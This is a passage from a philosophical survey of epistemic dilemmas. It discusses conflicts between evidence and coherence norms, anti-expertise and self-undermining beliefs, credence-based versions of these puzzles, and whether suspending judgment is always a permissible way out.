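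Titelbaum also argues that testimony can't make such mistakes rational. Suppose a rule says that people may and should believe whatever they are told, and someone tells Mabel that nobody should ever believe what they are told. The rule would then permit her to believe something while thinking that she shouldn't. Adding an exception for testimony that contradicts the rule isn't enough, because several rules together can cause the same problem. Suppose Mabel can see that she has hands and is told that either nobody should believe testimony or she has no hands. This statement doesn't contradict the testimony rule on its own, but if she believes it, believes what she sees, and draws the obvious conclusion, she again believes that nobody should believe testimony. Titelbaum concludes that every rule needs an exception for falsehoods about what rationality requires.

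The thesis is hard to accept in cases of disagreement. Suppose Greg correctly works out an arithmetic problem, and a thousand people he knows are much better at arithmetic tell him that he got it wrong. On Titelbaum's view, it would be irrational for Greg to believe that his figures support their answer, and he should stick to his own. Titelbaum accepts this because the calculation is as accessible to Greg after he meets the experts as it was before. But the experts give Greg reason to doubt that he did the calculation properly, and still having access to it doesn't remove that reason.

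The argument from the enkratic requirement also proves less than it seems to. It starts by assuming that some flawless combination of attitudes is available to Mabel, and Titelbaum defines a rational dilemma as a situation in which there isn't one. In a dilemma, no attitude is permitted, so no false belief about rationality is permitted either. A defender of dilemmas can therefore accept the fixed-point thesis as Titelbaum states it and still hold that Mabel's evidence requires her to have the false belief. To rule this out, Titelbaum must also assume that people are always permitted to believe what their total evidence supports, which someone who thinks that evidence and coherence conflict will deny. The argument about testimony has the same limitation, because its rule permits beliefs as well as requiring them.

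Worsnip raises a different challenge for anyone who thinks the two levels always match. If Marple's verdict makes one claim more probable than the other, it would be a remarkable coincidence if Mabel were never required to believe one without the other. The likeliest explanation of such a match is that mismatched attitudes would be incoherent, and that coherence limits what evidence can require. This would be a problem for Worsnip's usual opponents, who think coherence is only a by-product of following the evidence. Opponents of dilemmas would welcome it, since evidence would then never require anyone to be incoherent.

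### Requirements and permissions

One could also weaken the evidence norm. Perhaps people are never required to believe something merely because it is very probable, and Mabel is permitted, but not required, to believe Marple's verdict on the clues. Worsnip's case against the idea that coherence is a by-product of following the evidence would survive this change, because Mabel could still be incoherent without going against her evidence. But she would no longer be in a dilemma, since she could suspend judgment both about the vicar and about what the clues support without breaking either norm.

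This reply is promising when the probability is barely high enough for belief. It is less convincing when Marple's record is nearly perfect and Mabel has no reason to doubt her, because refusing to believe her then looks like failing to respond to the evidence.

### Whether akratic attitudes are irrational

Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson and Claire Field reject the coherence norm. They hold that if Mabel's evidence supports both attitudes, she may have both.

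In Weatherson's example, as Titelbaum presents it, a woman named Frances correctly thinks that one should lie to prevent a murder. At university, brilliant Kantian professors give her arguments against lying that are much stronger than any reply she can offer. Then a man with an axe comes to the door and asks where her flatmate is. If she lies, he will go to the police station across the road and be arrested. Weatherson thinks that Frances should lie, but should also believe that lying is wrong, because she has excellent testimony that it is. He thinks something similar can happen with beliefs.

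Titelbaum replies that if the professors' expertise is good enough to settle what Frances should believe about lying, it should also settle what she should intend to do, and if the reasons for lying outweigh their expertise, they are also reasons to doubt what the professors taught her. This assumes that a reason has the same weight for belief as for intention, and Worsnip's oracle suggests that it may not. But Titelbaum is right that the example alone doesn't refute the enkratic requirement. Frances might even be in a dilemma, where every option is wrong in some way.

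Field goes further and holds that incoherence sometimes has epistemic benefits. For example, if a person has good evidence for each of two beliefs and gives one up for the sake of coherence, she loses a belief that her evidence supports, and it may be the true one. Field also disagrees with dilemmists, who think that Mabel is irrational whether or not she holds the akratic combination. Field thinks that holding it can be entirely rational.

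Sophie Horowitz argued in 2014 that akratic attitudes license bad inferences and bad bets. In a variant of the story, the clues do point to the maid, and Marple wrongly tells Mabel that they point to nobody. If Mabel may remain 95% confident that the maid did it while being 95% confident that the clues don't support this, she should be at least 90% confident that both are true. She can then infer that she was lucky to identify the murderer from worthless clues. She should also be willing to pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the maid is guilty and the clues don't support believing it. This is a terrible bet, because the ticket pays nothing if Marple is wrong and has only one chance in ten of paying if she is right, since the maid is then just one of ten suspects.

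But akratic attitudes don't always lead to bad bets. Williamson described a clock with no marks on its face. Suppose its hand moves in one-minute steps and now points to minute 20, but a viewer can see where it points only to within a minute. Her evidence leaves open 19, 20 and 21, and she should regard them as equally likely, so her credence that the hand points to 19 or 21 should be 2/3. But if it points to 19, her evidence leaves open 18, 19 and 20, which makes "19 or 21" only 1/3 likely. The same is true if it points to 21. So she should also have a credence of 2/3 that her evidence supports "19 or 21" less than she believes it. A ticket that pays $100 if both claims are true is worth two thirds of $100, as her credences suggest.

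Titelbaum acknowledges that one can turn the clock into a counterexample to the enkratic requirement, but sets it aside because the viewer can't tell exactly what her evidence is. (If she could tell that it left open only 19, 20 and 21, she could work out that the hand points to 20.) The clock case suggests that the requirement has exceptions, but it does little to defend Mabel's akratic attitudes, because Mabel knows which clues she found and is mistaken only about what they show.

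### The author and the demand for consistency

Another possible conflict arises when an author has carefully checked every claim in her book. Each claim is very likely to be true, but if the book is long enough, it is also very likely to contain an error. If her evidence requires her to believe everything that is this likely, she ought to believe each claim and also believe that at least one of them is false, and those beliefs are inconsistent.

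Worsnip agrees that the case refutes one supposed norm of coherence, that one must believe whatever follows from one's other beliefs. That norm would require the author to believe that her book is free of errors, which she thinks is almost certainly false, and it is incoherent to believe something while thinking it more likely false than true. No similar argument works against the norm of consistency, because the author could obey it by having no belief about whether the book contains an error. She would be ignoring her evidence, but withholding belief from something probable isn't incoherent.

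Some philosophers conclude that inconsistent beliefs can be perfectly rational when the evidence supports each of them. Worsnip objects that this begs the question by assuming that evidence is the only source of rational requirements on belief. Worsnip makes the same objection to those who reject the enkratic requirement because evidence can support akratic attitudes.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that consistency is required. On that question, the author's case differs from Mabel's because the author's credences fit together, and nobody could use them to sell her a bad bet. If anything is wrong with her inconsistent beliefs, it must come from the nature of outright belief. That makes the norm of consistency easier to give up than the enkratic requirement. Worsnip has no settled view of the author's case and leaves open whether she is required or only permitted to have the inconsistent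 beliefs.

### If all three claims are true

Suppose Mabel's total evidence does mislead her about itself, and both norms are binding. If she suspends judgment about the vicar and accepts Marple's verdict on the clues, she follows her evidence but is incoherent. If she believes that the vicar did it, she is coherent but believes something her evidence doesn't support. If she rejects Marple's verdict, she is also coherent but disregards excellent testimony. Hughes thinks she is then in a dilemma. Worsnip, who distinguishes what people have reason to believe from what it is rational for them to believe, now holds that coherence takes precedence in her case.

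Worsnip also hesitates to call the conflict epistemic in the strict sense, because the point of being coherent may not be to gain truth or knowledge. This is mostly a matter of terminology, because if rationality requires coherent beliefs, Mabel has the same difficulty whatever we call it.

Mabel's conflict, unlike the one over the replica mug, does not depend on a norm against false belief, so someone who regards truth as only an aim still has to deal with it. Hughes points out that the enkratic requirement creates a further conflict for those who accept the truth norm. The woman in the mug case ought not to believe that the mug is in the dishwasher, because it isn't. But rationality presumably requires her to believe that she ought to believe it. If she met both demands, she would lack a belief that she thinks she ought to have, which is akratic. This conflict could arise even if evidence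 never misled anyone about what it supports, since the woman's evidence misleads her only about the mug.

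## Beliefs that make themselves false

In the cases of the replica mug and Miss Marple's verdict, two norms conflict. But a single norm can cause trouble when the truth of a claim depends on whether someone believes it. Odegard's runner, for example, would lose the race if she were overconfident. She will win if and only if she does not believe that she will.

Philosophers call someone like this an anti-expert about the claim. A stranger case comes from Conee, and Raleigh quotes Christensen's version of it in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*. A neurologist has watched many trials of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. She is confident that her own brain is not in that state. Once she is wearing the device, it is no longer clear what she should think.

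The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" has the same structure but doesn't depend on a race or a device. If a woman called Selma believes it of herself, it is false, and if she doesn't, it is true.

Decision theorists discuss a similar problem about action. A man can travel to Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the man will choose and will be waiting there, and Death's predictions are very reliable. As soon as the man settles on one city, he has reason to prefer the other. But he has only two options, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment.

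### One norm and one proposition

Under one norm, people ought to believe what their evidence proves and ought not to believe what it disproves. Suppose a runner knows that she will win if and only if she doesn't believe she will.

1. If she believes that she will win, and knows that she believes it, she can infer that she will lose. She then believes something that her evidence disproves.
2. If she doesn't believe that she will win, and knows that she doesn't, she can infer that she will win. She then fails to believe something that her evidence proves.

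She breaks the norm whether or not she believes it. Disbelief and suspended judgment are both ways of not believing it, and disbelief is worse because she would also be convinced that she will lose.

Both steps assume that she can tell whether she believes she will win, which doesn't require perfect insight into herself. If she believed it without noticing, her evidence would consist mainly of her training times, and her belief would be a reasonable response to them. She could then wrongly infer that she doesn't believe it, since she thinks she will win and knows that she will win only if she doesn't believe it.

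Hughes argues that many replies to other dilemmas are unavailable here because there is only one norm. One can't say that truth is merely an aim while rationality is a requirement, or that one norm outranks the other. Hughes is right if the runner's self-knowledge is simply an ability she has. But if rationality also requires her to know what she believes, there are two norms, and she could obey the first by breaking the second.

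Some beliefs that would make themselves false don't create this problem. Nobody can correctly believe "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", because anyone who believed the whole claim would believe the first part and so make the second part false. Sorensen calls such claims "blindspots". But failing to believe a blindspot doesn't make it true. Someone who sees the rain can believe that it is raining and reject the rest. Similarly, a navigator who is wrong whenever she has an opinion about which way to turn can suspend judgment. Suspending judgment doesn't solve the runner's problem, because her lack of belief guarantees that she will win.

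### The problem in terms of credences

The problem arises for credences as well as for all-or-nothing belief. Suppose that a claim p is true if and only if Selma's credence in p is below 0.5, and that she knows both this and her own credence.

If her credence in p is below 0.5, p is true and she can be certain of it, so her evidence supports a credence of 1. If her credence is 0.5 or higher, p is false, and her evidence supports a credence of 0. So whatever her credence is, her evidence supports a different one.

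She might look for the credence that comes closest to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.2 has an error of 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and so does a credence of 0.8. Below 0.5, the error shrinks as her credence rises but stays above 0.25. At 0.5, the claim becomes false and the error is 0.25. Above 0.5, the error grows again, so 0.5 is the most accurate credence she can have.

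Selma's evidence doesn't support a credence of 0.5 in p. If she has that credence, she knows that p is false, and someone who knows that a claim is false shouldn't be undecided about it. She would be keeping her credence at 0.5 only because of what would happen to p if she lowered it. That reason can seem good enough because it is natural to think that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, and Caie's *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* describes the temptation to derive what credences people ought to have from facts about what is epistemically good.

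Minimising error can even lead to incoherence. Suppose Selma also has a credence in the negation of p and wants the smallest total error. She should then have a credence of 0.5 in p, which makes p false, and a credence of 1 in its negation. Her total error is 0.25, but her credences add up to 1.5. She would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if p is true, and $100 for one that pays $100 if p is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if she buys both, she is certain to lose $50.

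Imperfect self-knowledge offers a better way out. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, argues that even an ideally rational person shouldn't be certain what her credences are. People can be wrong about their credences, and an ideal thinker would need evidence that she never is. That evidence could hardly justify complete certainty. Suppose Selma's credence in p is 0.5, but she can't tell whether it is 0.5 or very slightly less, and regards the two as equally likely. Since p is true only if her credence is below 0.5, she should have a credence of 0.5 in p. Her actual credence therefore fits her evidence.

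This works only as long as she is quite unsure of her own credence. Suppose a brain scanner shows a green light when her credence in p is below 0.5 and a red light otherwise, and is right 99% of the time. If the light is red, she should be almost certain that p is false, and if it is green, she should be almost certain that p is true. Either response would normally make the light change. So good evidence about which side of 0.5 her credence is on is enough to bring the problem back, even if she isn't certain what her credence is.

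### Refusing to believe that one is an anti-expert

In 1987 Sorensen proposed that a rational person should refuse to believe that she is an anti-expert of this kind, however strong the evidence. On this view, the neurologist should conclude that the device doesn't work on her, and the runner that overconfidence won't slow her down. Sorensen compares anti-expertise with claims such as "I have no evidence about anything", which he thinks no evidence could make it rational to believe. He does allow a rational person to become somewhat more confident that she is an anti-expert, and to believe that she might be one.

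The comparison is not very close. Any evidence that a person has no evidence would refute the claim it was meant to support. The trials of the device don't refute the claim they support, and they would give a bystander excellent reason to think the neurologist is about to become an anti-expert.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, support a similar restriction by proving limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a subject. They assume, as Christensen explains, that rational people are coherent, certain of what their credences are, and reasonably accurate about them. In Selma's case, I will use "the trap" for the statement that p is true if and only if her credence in p is below 0.5.

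Suppose she knows that her credence in p is 0.5 or more. She then knows that the trap is real only if p is false, so her credence in the trap should be 1 minus her credence in p, which is at most 0.5. Now suppose she knows that her credence in p is below 0.5. The trap is then real only if p is true, so her credence in the trap should equal her credence in p, which is below 0.5. She cannot coherently be more than 50% confident that she is in the trap in either case.

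A similar limit applies to someone's opinions on a whole subject. If she has a credence of x in a claim, she expects an error of (1 − x)² with probability x, if the claim is true, and an error of x² with probability 1 − x, if it is false. Her expected error is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.25. A credence of 0.5 in every claim would give an error of exactly 0.25. So nobody who is coherent and knows her own credences can expect her opinions to be less accurate than having no opinion either way.

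In Egan and Elga's example, this looks like good advice. A geologist studies the record of a colleague, Professor Z, and concludes that Z's views about geology are badly wrong. Then she finds out that she is Professor Z. She should change those views rather than keep holding them while thinking they are terrible. Once she has changed them, she no longer has to think of herself as an anti-expert.

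The geologist can do this because changing her mind doesn't change the rocks. If the neurologist changes her mind, the device makes her new opinion wrong too. The proof shows that she can't coherently accept that this will happen, but it doesn't show that her evidence is weak. If the trials make it 99% likely that the device will work on her, and coherence limits her confidence to 50%, she faces a conflict between evidence and coherence much like Mabel's.

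Christensen also questions how far the result applies, because it assumes that people are certain of their own credences. Suppose psychologists tell him that, like most people brought up in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should think that this credence is far too high if he has it, since hardly any of the millions of people who have it are the Messiah. He can think so coherently because he doubts that he has it, but he couldn't if he were sure. In some cases, being fairly sure is enough to make someone incoherent. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny, is 90% sure that this is her credence, and thinks that sun is only 60% likely if it is. Her last two opinions imply that her credence in sun should be between 0.54 and 0.64, so she is incoherent.

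In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) replies to Egan and Elga that real people can become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. Egan and Elga's proof doesn't rule this out, because real people are often incoherent and wrong about what they believe.

### An anti-expert who needs no evidence

Sorensen's proposal works only if there is evidence to refuse, and Raleigh describes a case in which there is none. Selma considers forming the belief "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" picks out everything going on in her mind at the time, including that belief. If she formed it, it would be false, just as the thought "I am not this tall" would be false if she had it while holding a hand on top of her head to indicate the height.

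Suppose she doesn't form the belief. Call the state she would have been in if she had formed it M*, which is just like her present state except for the added belief. She would have believed that she isn't in M*, and that is true, because she isn't. She can therefore work out in advance that the claim will be true if she doesn't believe it and false if she does. Her reasoning doesn't rely on a track record or brain scan, so she has nothing to distrust.

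She could avoid this particular problem by first changing her mind about something else, such as what to have for dinner. If she then believed that she isn't in M*, she would be right, because adding that belief to her new state wouldn't put her in M*. But "I am not in this total mental state" would now pick out another state, and she would face the same problem with that one.

"I do not believe this sentence" also resists Sorensen's proposal, since anyone who understands it can see how its truth depends on what they believe. Raleigh thinks his own example is better because Selma's claim about her mental state is plainly either true or false, while one might doubt that "I do not believe this sentence" expresses anything that could be true or false.

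The example counts against refusing the evidence, but it doesn't show that she breaks a norm by not forming the belief. People leave many obvious truths about themselves unbelieved without doing anything wrong. To establish a dilemma, Raleigh needs the stronger claim that she ought to believe this one when she is considering it and can see that it is true.

### Suspending judgment

Conee thought anti-experts should suspend judgment. He gave the same answer for a wider class of cases, discussed by Odegard, Kroon and others, in which believing something would destroy the evidence for it. For example, a juror might know that she will forget the testimony as soon as she makes up her mind. The testimony proves that the defendant is guilty, but if she believed this, she would no longer have that evidence.

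Odegard thought the juror seems to do wrong whatever she does. She shouldn't deny the defendant's guilt, because she has good evidence of it. She shouldn't affirm it, because she would then lack good evidence for what she believed. And she shouldn't suspend judgment, because she would be withholding belief from something her evidence supports. Conee rejected the last step, arguing that if believing would make her lose crucial evidence, it wouldn't give her knowledge, and that foreseeing this removes her epistemic reason to believe. In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion agrees and regards the expected loss of evidence as an undercutting defeater.

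But the testimony is still a good guide to what the defendant did, so this isn't undercutting in the usual sense. In the usual case, like that of the cyclist who was facing the other way, the testimony was worthless from the start. Conee's reply depends instead on the view that the relevant evidence is what the juror would have while believing. Hughes describes a related proposal by Anna-Maria Eder, that it is rational to believe a claim only if the evidence for it is stable.

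The runner is a harder case. If she suspends judgment and notices that she has, she knows both that she doesn't believe she will win and that she will win if she doesn't believe it. It obviously follows that she will win. Conee says that she may decline to draw this conclusion. Sorensen objects that this is a low standard of rationality, and that an ideally rational and attentive thinker who accepted both premises would automatically accept the conclusion.

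Conee has a good answer to the first objection. Normally a person can draw a conclusion and keep her premises, but if the runner concludes that she will win, her premise that she doesn't believe she will win becomes false. Declining to draw that conclusion is therefore different from ignoring an ordinary proof.

But it is hard to see what her suspended judgment would consist of. Suppose a friend offers her an even bet that she will win. She knows that she isn't confident of winning, so she knows that she will win, and she should stake as much as she can. Yet someone who would stake her savings on winning seems to believe that she will win. If she turns the bet down, she gives up money that she could tell she would win.

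Conee's answer also doesn't carry over to credences, since Selma has no stable credence to adopt. Even a credence of 0.5, which might seem to express suspended judgment, makes p false, just as 0.8 does. According to Hughes, Nick Leonard argues that neither Conee's answer nor Sorensen's is available when the puzzle is presented in certain ways. The self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. If Selma suspends judgment about it and realises that she doesn't believe it, she believes that she doesn't believe it, which is what the sentence expresses. So she now believes the sentence, without having made any inference she could have declined. She therefore can't suspend judgment and also know that she has, unless she can have the sentence's content in mind without recognising it.

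### Indeterminate beliefs and indeterminate requirements

The derivation assumed that the runner either believes that she will win or doesn't. *Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) questions this kind of assumption by comparing such cases with the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "this sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it isn't, and if it isn't true, it is. Some logicians respond by giving up the general law that every claim either holds or doesn't. Caie argues that anyone who responds to the liar in this way should allow similar exceptions for claims about what people believe. They then needn't accept that Selma either believes the self-referential sentence or doesn't, which is a premise of the argument that she breaks a norm either way.

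The argument relies on Caie's view that, other things being equal, we should prefer the description of a person's mind that makes her most rational. Someone committed to ordinary logic has a strong reason to reject the indeterminate description, but someone who has already given up that logic in response to the liar paradox doesn't.

Caie acknowledges that indeterminate belief may be incompatible with theories on which each belief is a separate state in the mind, since such a state would either exist or not. It fits better with theories on which a person has a single overall state that distinguishes some ways the world might be from others, and particular beliefs are just ways of describing that state.

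Even so, the proposal works better for the sentence than for the race. If it is indeterminate whether the runner believes she will win, it should also be indeterminate whether she wins, but it will be clear who came first.

The puzzle also returns in a new form with the sentence "I do not determinately believe this sentence". If it is indeterminate whether Selma believes it, then she doesn't determinately believe it, so the sentence is true. If she can see this, her evidence proves the sentence and she ought to believe it. Brouwer (2014) raises this objection to Caie in *A paradox of rejection*, using a similar sentence. One could reply that it may also be indeterminate whether her belief is indeterminate, but Brouwer notes that we could then say at most that it is indeterminate whether she is in trouble.

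Leonard moves the indeterminacy from what Selma believes to what she ought to believe. There are several ways to resolve the conflict between the demands on her, none uniquely correct. Some permit her to believe the sentence and others don't. A response is determinately forbidden only if all of them forbid it, so she can avoid doing anything determinately wrong.

This lets her have an ordinary state of mind and lets the judges get an ordinary result. But it doesn't give her a faultless response, because what she does is not determinately permitted either. And in the runner's case, it is hard to see what is unsettled about the norm itself. If she believes that she will win, her evidence conclusively shows that she won't. Leonard can say that the demands are indeterminate because no attitude satisfies them, but a defender of dilemmas will think that a dilemma is simply a case in which no attitude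 satisfies the demands.

### Sets of probabilities

Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher at Bristol, also draws on theories of the liar paradox. In *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, she looks for indeterminate states of mind that don't undermine themselves. She represents such a state by a set of credences instead of a single number, where each member of the set is one admissible way of making the state precise.

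Selma's problem gives a simple illustration. If her credence in p is below 0.5, her evidence supports 1, and if it is 0.5 or more, her evidence supports 0. No single credence is stable, because her evidence always supports a different one. But suppose her credence is the set that contains just 0 and 1. If it is made precise as 0, the evidence supports 1, and if it is made precise as 1, the evidence supports 0. These results form the same set she started with, so the set is stable although neither of its members is.

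Logicians call a state that reproduces itself in this way a fixed point. Saul Kripke used fixed points to show how a language could contain its own word for truth while leaving sentences like the liar indeterminate. Hughes reports that Campbell-Moore, in her contribution to his collection, uses one version of Kripke's theory to avoid dilemmas of this kind.

The set means that it is indeterminate whether Selma is certain of p or certain that p is false. Someone with a credence of 0.5, by contrast, is unsure whether p is true. Selma's state is mathematically coherent, but it isn't obvious that a person could put herself in it, or how she should bet if she did.

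A different proposition creates the same kind of problem for sets of credences. Let q be true if and only if Selma's credence in q is not determinately 0.5 or more. If every member of her set is 0.5 or more, q is false and the evidence supports 0. If some member is lower, q is true and the evidence supports 1. No set is therefore stable; for example, a set containing 0 and 1 leads to 1 alone, which leads to 0, which leads back to 1. Bowen (2021) uses imprecise credences to represent suspended judgment in his solution to what he calls the Probabilistic Liar. He finds a similar difficulty for this solution and responds by letting the attitudes themselves be indeterminate.

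### Accepting the dilemma

Graham Priest and Brouwer conclude that some of these cases are genuine dilemmas, and Hughes also lists Raleigh among the philosophers who accept dilemmas. Priest considers the claim "it is irrational to believe this claim". Anyone who believed it would believe something she considered irrational to believe, which is irrational. So it is irrational to believe the claim. That makes the claim true, and since we have shown this, we ought to believe it. Priest, who thinks that some contradictions are true, accepts that we both ought and ought not to believe it.

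Brouwer's case concerns rejection, the attitude that a person expresses by answering "no" to a question. It relies on the norm that nobody should both accept and reject the same thing. It doesn't require a true contradiction or mention truth, falsity or evidence. Let R be the claim "I reject R". Brouwer considers an ideal thinker who is fully aware of her own attitudes. She accepts that she has an attitude exactly when she has it, and she rejects that claim if she lacks the attitude.

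If this thinker accepts R, she accepts that she rejects it. She therefore does reject it, so she both accepts and rejects R. If she rejects R, she accepts that she rejects it, which is to accept R. If she does neither, she rejects the claim that she rejects R, because she doesn't reject it. But that claim is R, so she rejects R and the previous case applies. Whatever she does, she ends up both accepting and rejecting R.

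Brouwer thinks that the thinker is irrational but has an excuse, since she couldn't have avoided it. But Brouwer acknowledges that the argument shows only that an ideal thinker either has irrational attitudes or is less than fully aware of her own mind. A philosopher who rejects dilemmas can choose the second option and say that ideal rationality doesn't include complete self-awareness. Christensen's argument about credences only partly supports this reply, because he denies that ideal thinkers must be certain of their attitudes, whereas Brouwer requires only that they accept that they have those attitudes.

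Complete self-awareness is a demanding requirement, but the simpler cases require much less. The runner only has to know whether she expects to win, and it would be odd if she could stay rational only by being unable to tell whether she does.

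## Whether suspending judgment, or having no view, is always a way out

Suspending judgment doesn't help the runner, but in most other cases it looks like an easy way to avoid a dilemma. Someone who doesn't know what to think can leave the question open, and if that is wrong too, perhaps she can have no view at all.

Suspending judgment is different from having no view. Alexander's *The Problem of Respecting Higher-Order Doubt* (2013) contrasts a person who suspends judgment about whether God exists with a terrier, which has no view on the matter. Someone who denies that epistemic dilemmas exist needs only one of these responses to be always permissible.

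### When suspending judgment is a mistake

Suspending judgment is not always permissible. Hughes describes a murder trial in which the weapon belonged to the defendant, his fingerprints and DNA were all over the crime scene, a camera filmed him committing the murder, the body was in his basement, and nobody could have framed him. A juror who suspends judgment about his guilt makes a mistake, even if it is a more cautious one than convicting someone on a hunch.

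In *Epistemic Feedback Loops*, Hughes explains why suspending judgment is sometimes wrong. Most people should suspend judgment about whether there were exactly 2,991 tigers in India at noon on July 7, 2020, because believing it would only be a guess. But they shouldn't suspend judgment about whether Angela Merkel's father was over five meters tall, because they are in a position to know that he wasn't. Hughes thinks the mind has the function of producing knowledge for use in action, so a mind that resists knowledge is working badly.

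This leaves suspending judgment as a safe response when the evidence supports neither answer. Some philosophers have tried to construct cases in which suspending judgment is wrong even then.

### A hundred mathematicians

Turri, in *A puzzle about withholding*, imagines one hundred eminent mathematicians who have spent hours discussing whether certain axioms entail a certain claim. A pollster with no evidence of her own asks each of them what she should think. They all tell her that she shouldn't suspend judgment, and they say nothing more.

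The pollster has no evidence about whether the axioms entail the claim, so she shouldn't believe that they do or that they don't. But a hundred experts have told her not to suspend judgment either. If they had told her not to believe it, she ought to have taken their advice, and Turri doesn't see why this advice should be different.

She could also take no position, which Turri calls withdrawing. He compares it to backing away from a balance scale instead of stepping onto the left side, the right side or the center. But he thinks this option may also fail if we change the story so that the mathematicians tell her not to remain noncommittal in any way. This amounts to telling her to believe one answer or the other, but she can only pick arbitrarily, which she shouldn't do. Turri ends the paper puzzled rather than convinced that there are dilemmas.

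The simplest reply is that the pollster should suspend judgment anyway. Juan Comesaña defends this reply in *On A Puzzle About Withholding*. He argues that evidence justifies believing a claim by supporting it, disbelieving it by supporting its negation, and suspending judgment by supporting neither. The mathematicians' advice supports neither, so the pollster should suspend judgment about the axioms. She should also believe that the mathematicians have made up their minds and that she doesn't know which way.

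Flowerree's *When in Doubt, Withhold* (2021) gives a similar answer. On this view, a rational person believes a claim if the evidence for it is strong enough, disbelieves it if the evidence against it is strong enough, and otherwise suspends judgment. The pollster can see that her evidence is not strong enough for belief or disbelief, so she can conclude that she should suspend judgment, and this defeats the experts' testimony.

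Turri grants that a lack of evidence is a reason to suspend judgment, but thinks that a hundred experts may outweigh it. It would also beg the question to assume that suspending judgment is right whenever belief and disbelief are both wrong, since that amounts to denying that there are dilemmas. Alexander makes this point about a similar principle. He accepts that suspending judgment is the default, but only in the way that keeping a promise is. There is a reason to do it, but something else may defeat that reason.

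Even so, a simpler case suggests that Comesaña and Flowerree are right. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, looks at it under her hand and says, "You shouldn't be undecided about how it landed." She evidently knows the answer, but until she reveals it, everyone else should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, so her advice suits only someone who can see the coin.

The pollster can reason the same way. If the mathematicians don't realize that she has no evidence of her own, their advice doesn't fit her situation. If they do realize it, they are telling her that a person with no evidence for either answer shouldn't suspend judgment. That is a claim about epistemology, and mathematicians aren't the obvious authorities on it, though Turri is willing to add to the example that they are also trained epistemologists. The pollster would then have misleading evidence about what her evidence supports,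 like the evidence Miss Marple gave Mabel, and the mathematics would no longer matter.

### Not knowing which attitude is justified

Alexander's own case also concerns doubts about what the evidence supports. Hughes says the person in it has evidence that every attitude would be irrational, but the case requires only that the person have good reason to be unsure which attitude is justified.

In one example, the members of a jury agree that the evidence doesn't show the defendant to be innocent, but disagree about whether it is strong enough to justify believing he is guilty. A conscientious juror finds both sides' arguments compelling and can't decide between them. She shouldn't believe he is guilty, because it would be incoherent to think, "He is guilty, but I can't tell whether I am justified in believing it."

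Richard Feldman had already defended this restriction on belief, and Alexander extends it to every attitude, including suspended judgment. On his principle, an attitude is justified only if the person is not justified in denying that it is justified, or in suspending judgment about whether it is. The juror can't tell whether she is justified in suspending judgment, so she isn't justified in suspending judgment either. She is sure that disbelief would be wrong, so she has no justified attitude left.

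Philosophers can easily end up in this position. Suppose a philosopher concludes that free will is compatible with determinism, but an equally competent colleague disagrees. If the philosopher is also undecided about how to respond to such disagreements, she should be unsure whether her belief is justified.

Flowerree rejects the extension to suspended judgment. If the juror says, "I can't tell whether the evidence shows that he is guilty," it makes sense for her to add, "so I suspend judgment," but not, "so I believe that he is."

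Flowerree concludes that there are two grounds for suspending judgment. One is that the evidence is inconclusive, as when someone knows that half the balls in an urn are red and half are white, and wonders what color the next one will be. The other is that the person can't work out what her evidence shows. Suppose she has complicated instructions that would reveal the color of the next ball if she followed them correctly. If she isn't confident of her answer after several hours, she should suspend judgment, even though she knows that her evidence settles the question.

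This seems right about the conscientious juror, but the second ground may excuse too much. Flowerree accepts that two people with the same evidence may rationally respond differently. If Sherlock Holmes can see that the clues clear Moriarty and Watson can't, Holmes should believe Moriarty is innocent and Watson should suspend judgment. That is harmless when Watson is merely slow. But Alexander mentions a racist juror who gives too little credit to a black witness. If prejudice prevents this juror from appreciating the testimony, Flowerree's rule seems to require him to suspend judgment. Flowerree raises a similar worry about Silva's and Smithies's views, but the rule doesn't exclude such cases.

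### Evidence gathered badly

In the cases Hughes calls epistemic feedback loops, people have plenty of evidence for one answer, but only because of something in their own minds. Camille, a powerful chief executive, wants her company to be financially stable. She unknowingly pressures her finance director to tell her that it is, and then believes him. Levi fears that his football teammates dislike him, so he unconsciously looks for signs that they like him and avoids signs that they don't. Finn has an unconscious racist bias that makes his black neighbor's neutral expression look angry to him.

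It would be odd for any of them to suspend judgment, given the evidence they now have. But their beliefs also seem irrational, because they could so easily have acquired misleading evidence. Camille would have received the same reassurance if the company had been in trouble.

Hughes accounts for both reactions by separating acquiring evidence from responding to it, and holds that an attitude is rational only if both are done well. People acquire evidence well if their way of acquiring it would not mislead them in normal circumstances. They respond to it well if their way of responding, when applied to properly acquired evidence, would normally lead them to believe what they are in a position to know and to suspend judgment otherwise.

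By this standard, the woman with the replica mug is wrong but rational, because only something as unusual as the theft would mislead someone who simply looks. Camille's belief fails at the first stage. If she suspended judgment, she would fail at the second stage as well.

Hughes concludes that Camille, Levi and Finn are in dilemmas, but only because they have already broken a norm against acquiring evidence badly. In this respect they resemble someone who makes two promises she can't both keep. Donagan thought such cases were no flaw in a moral theory, and an opponent of epistemic dilemmas could say the same about Camille's case.

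There are two differences, however. First, the person who makes the promises knows what she is doing, while Camille faces a dilemma only if she does not. If Finn knew that his own suspicion had made his neighbor look angry, the angry look would no longer be evidence of anger, and he could suspend judgment. Second, a person who breaks one of two incompatible promises does a further wrong, because she lets someone down, but it is less clear that Camille does anything further wrong when she believes her finance director. One could say that her only mistake was to intimidate him, and that her belief is now the right response to what he told her.

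On Hughes's definition, that single mistake makes every attitude she could take irrational, so the dilemma follows rather easily. Finn's case supports Hughes better, since few people would call Finn's belief about his neighbor perfectly rational.

Hughes also assumes, for simplicity, that people always believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment. If Camille could have no view about her company's finances, she might still have a way out.

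### The argument that nobody has a duty to believe

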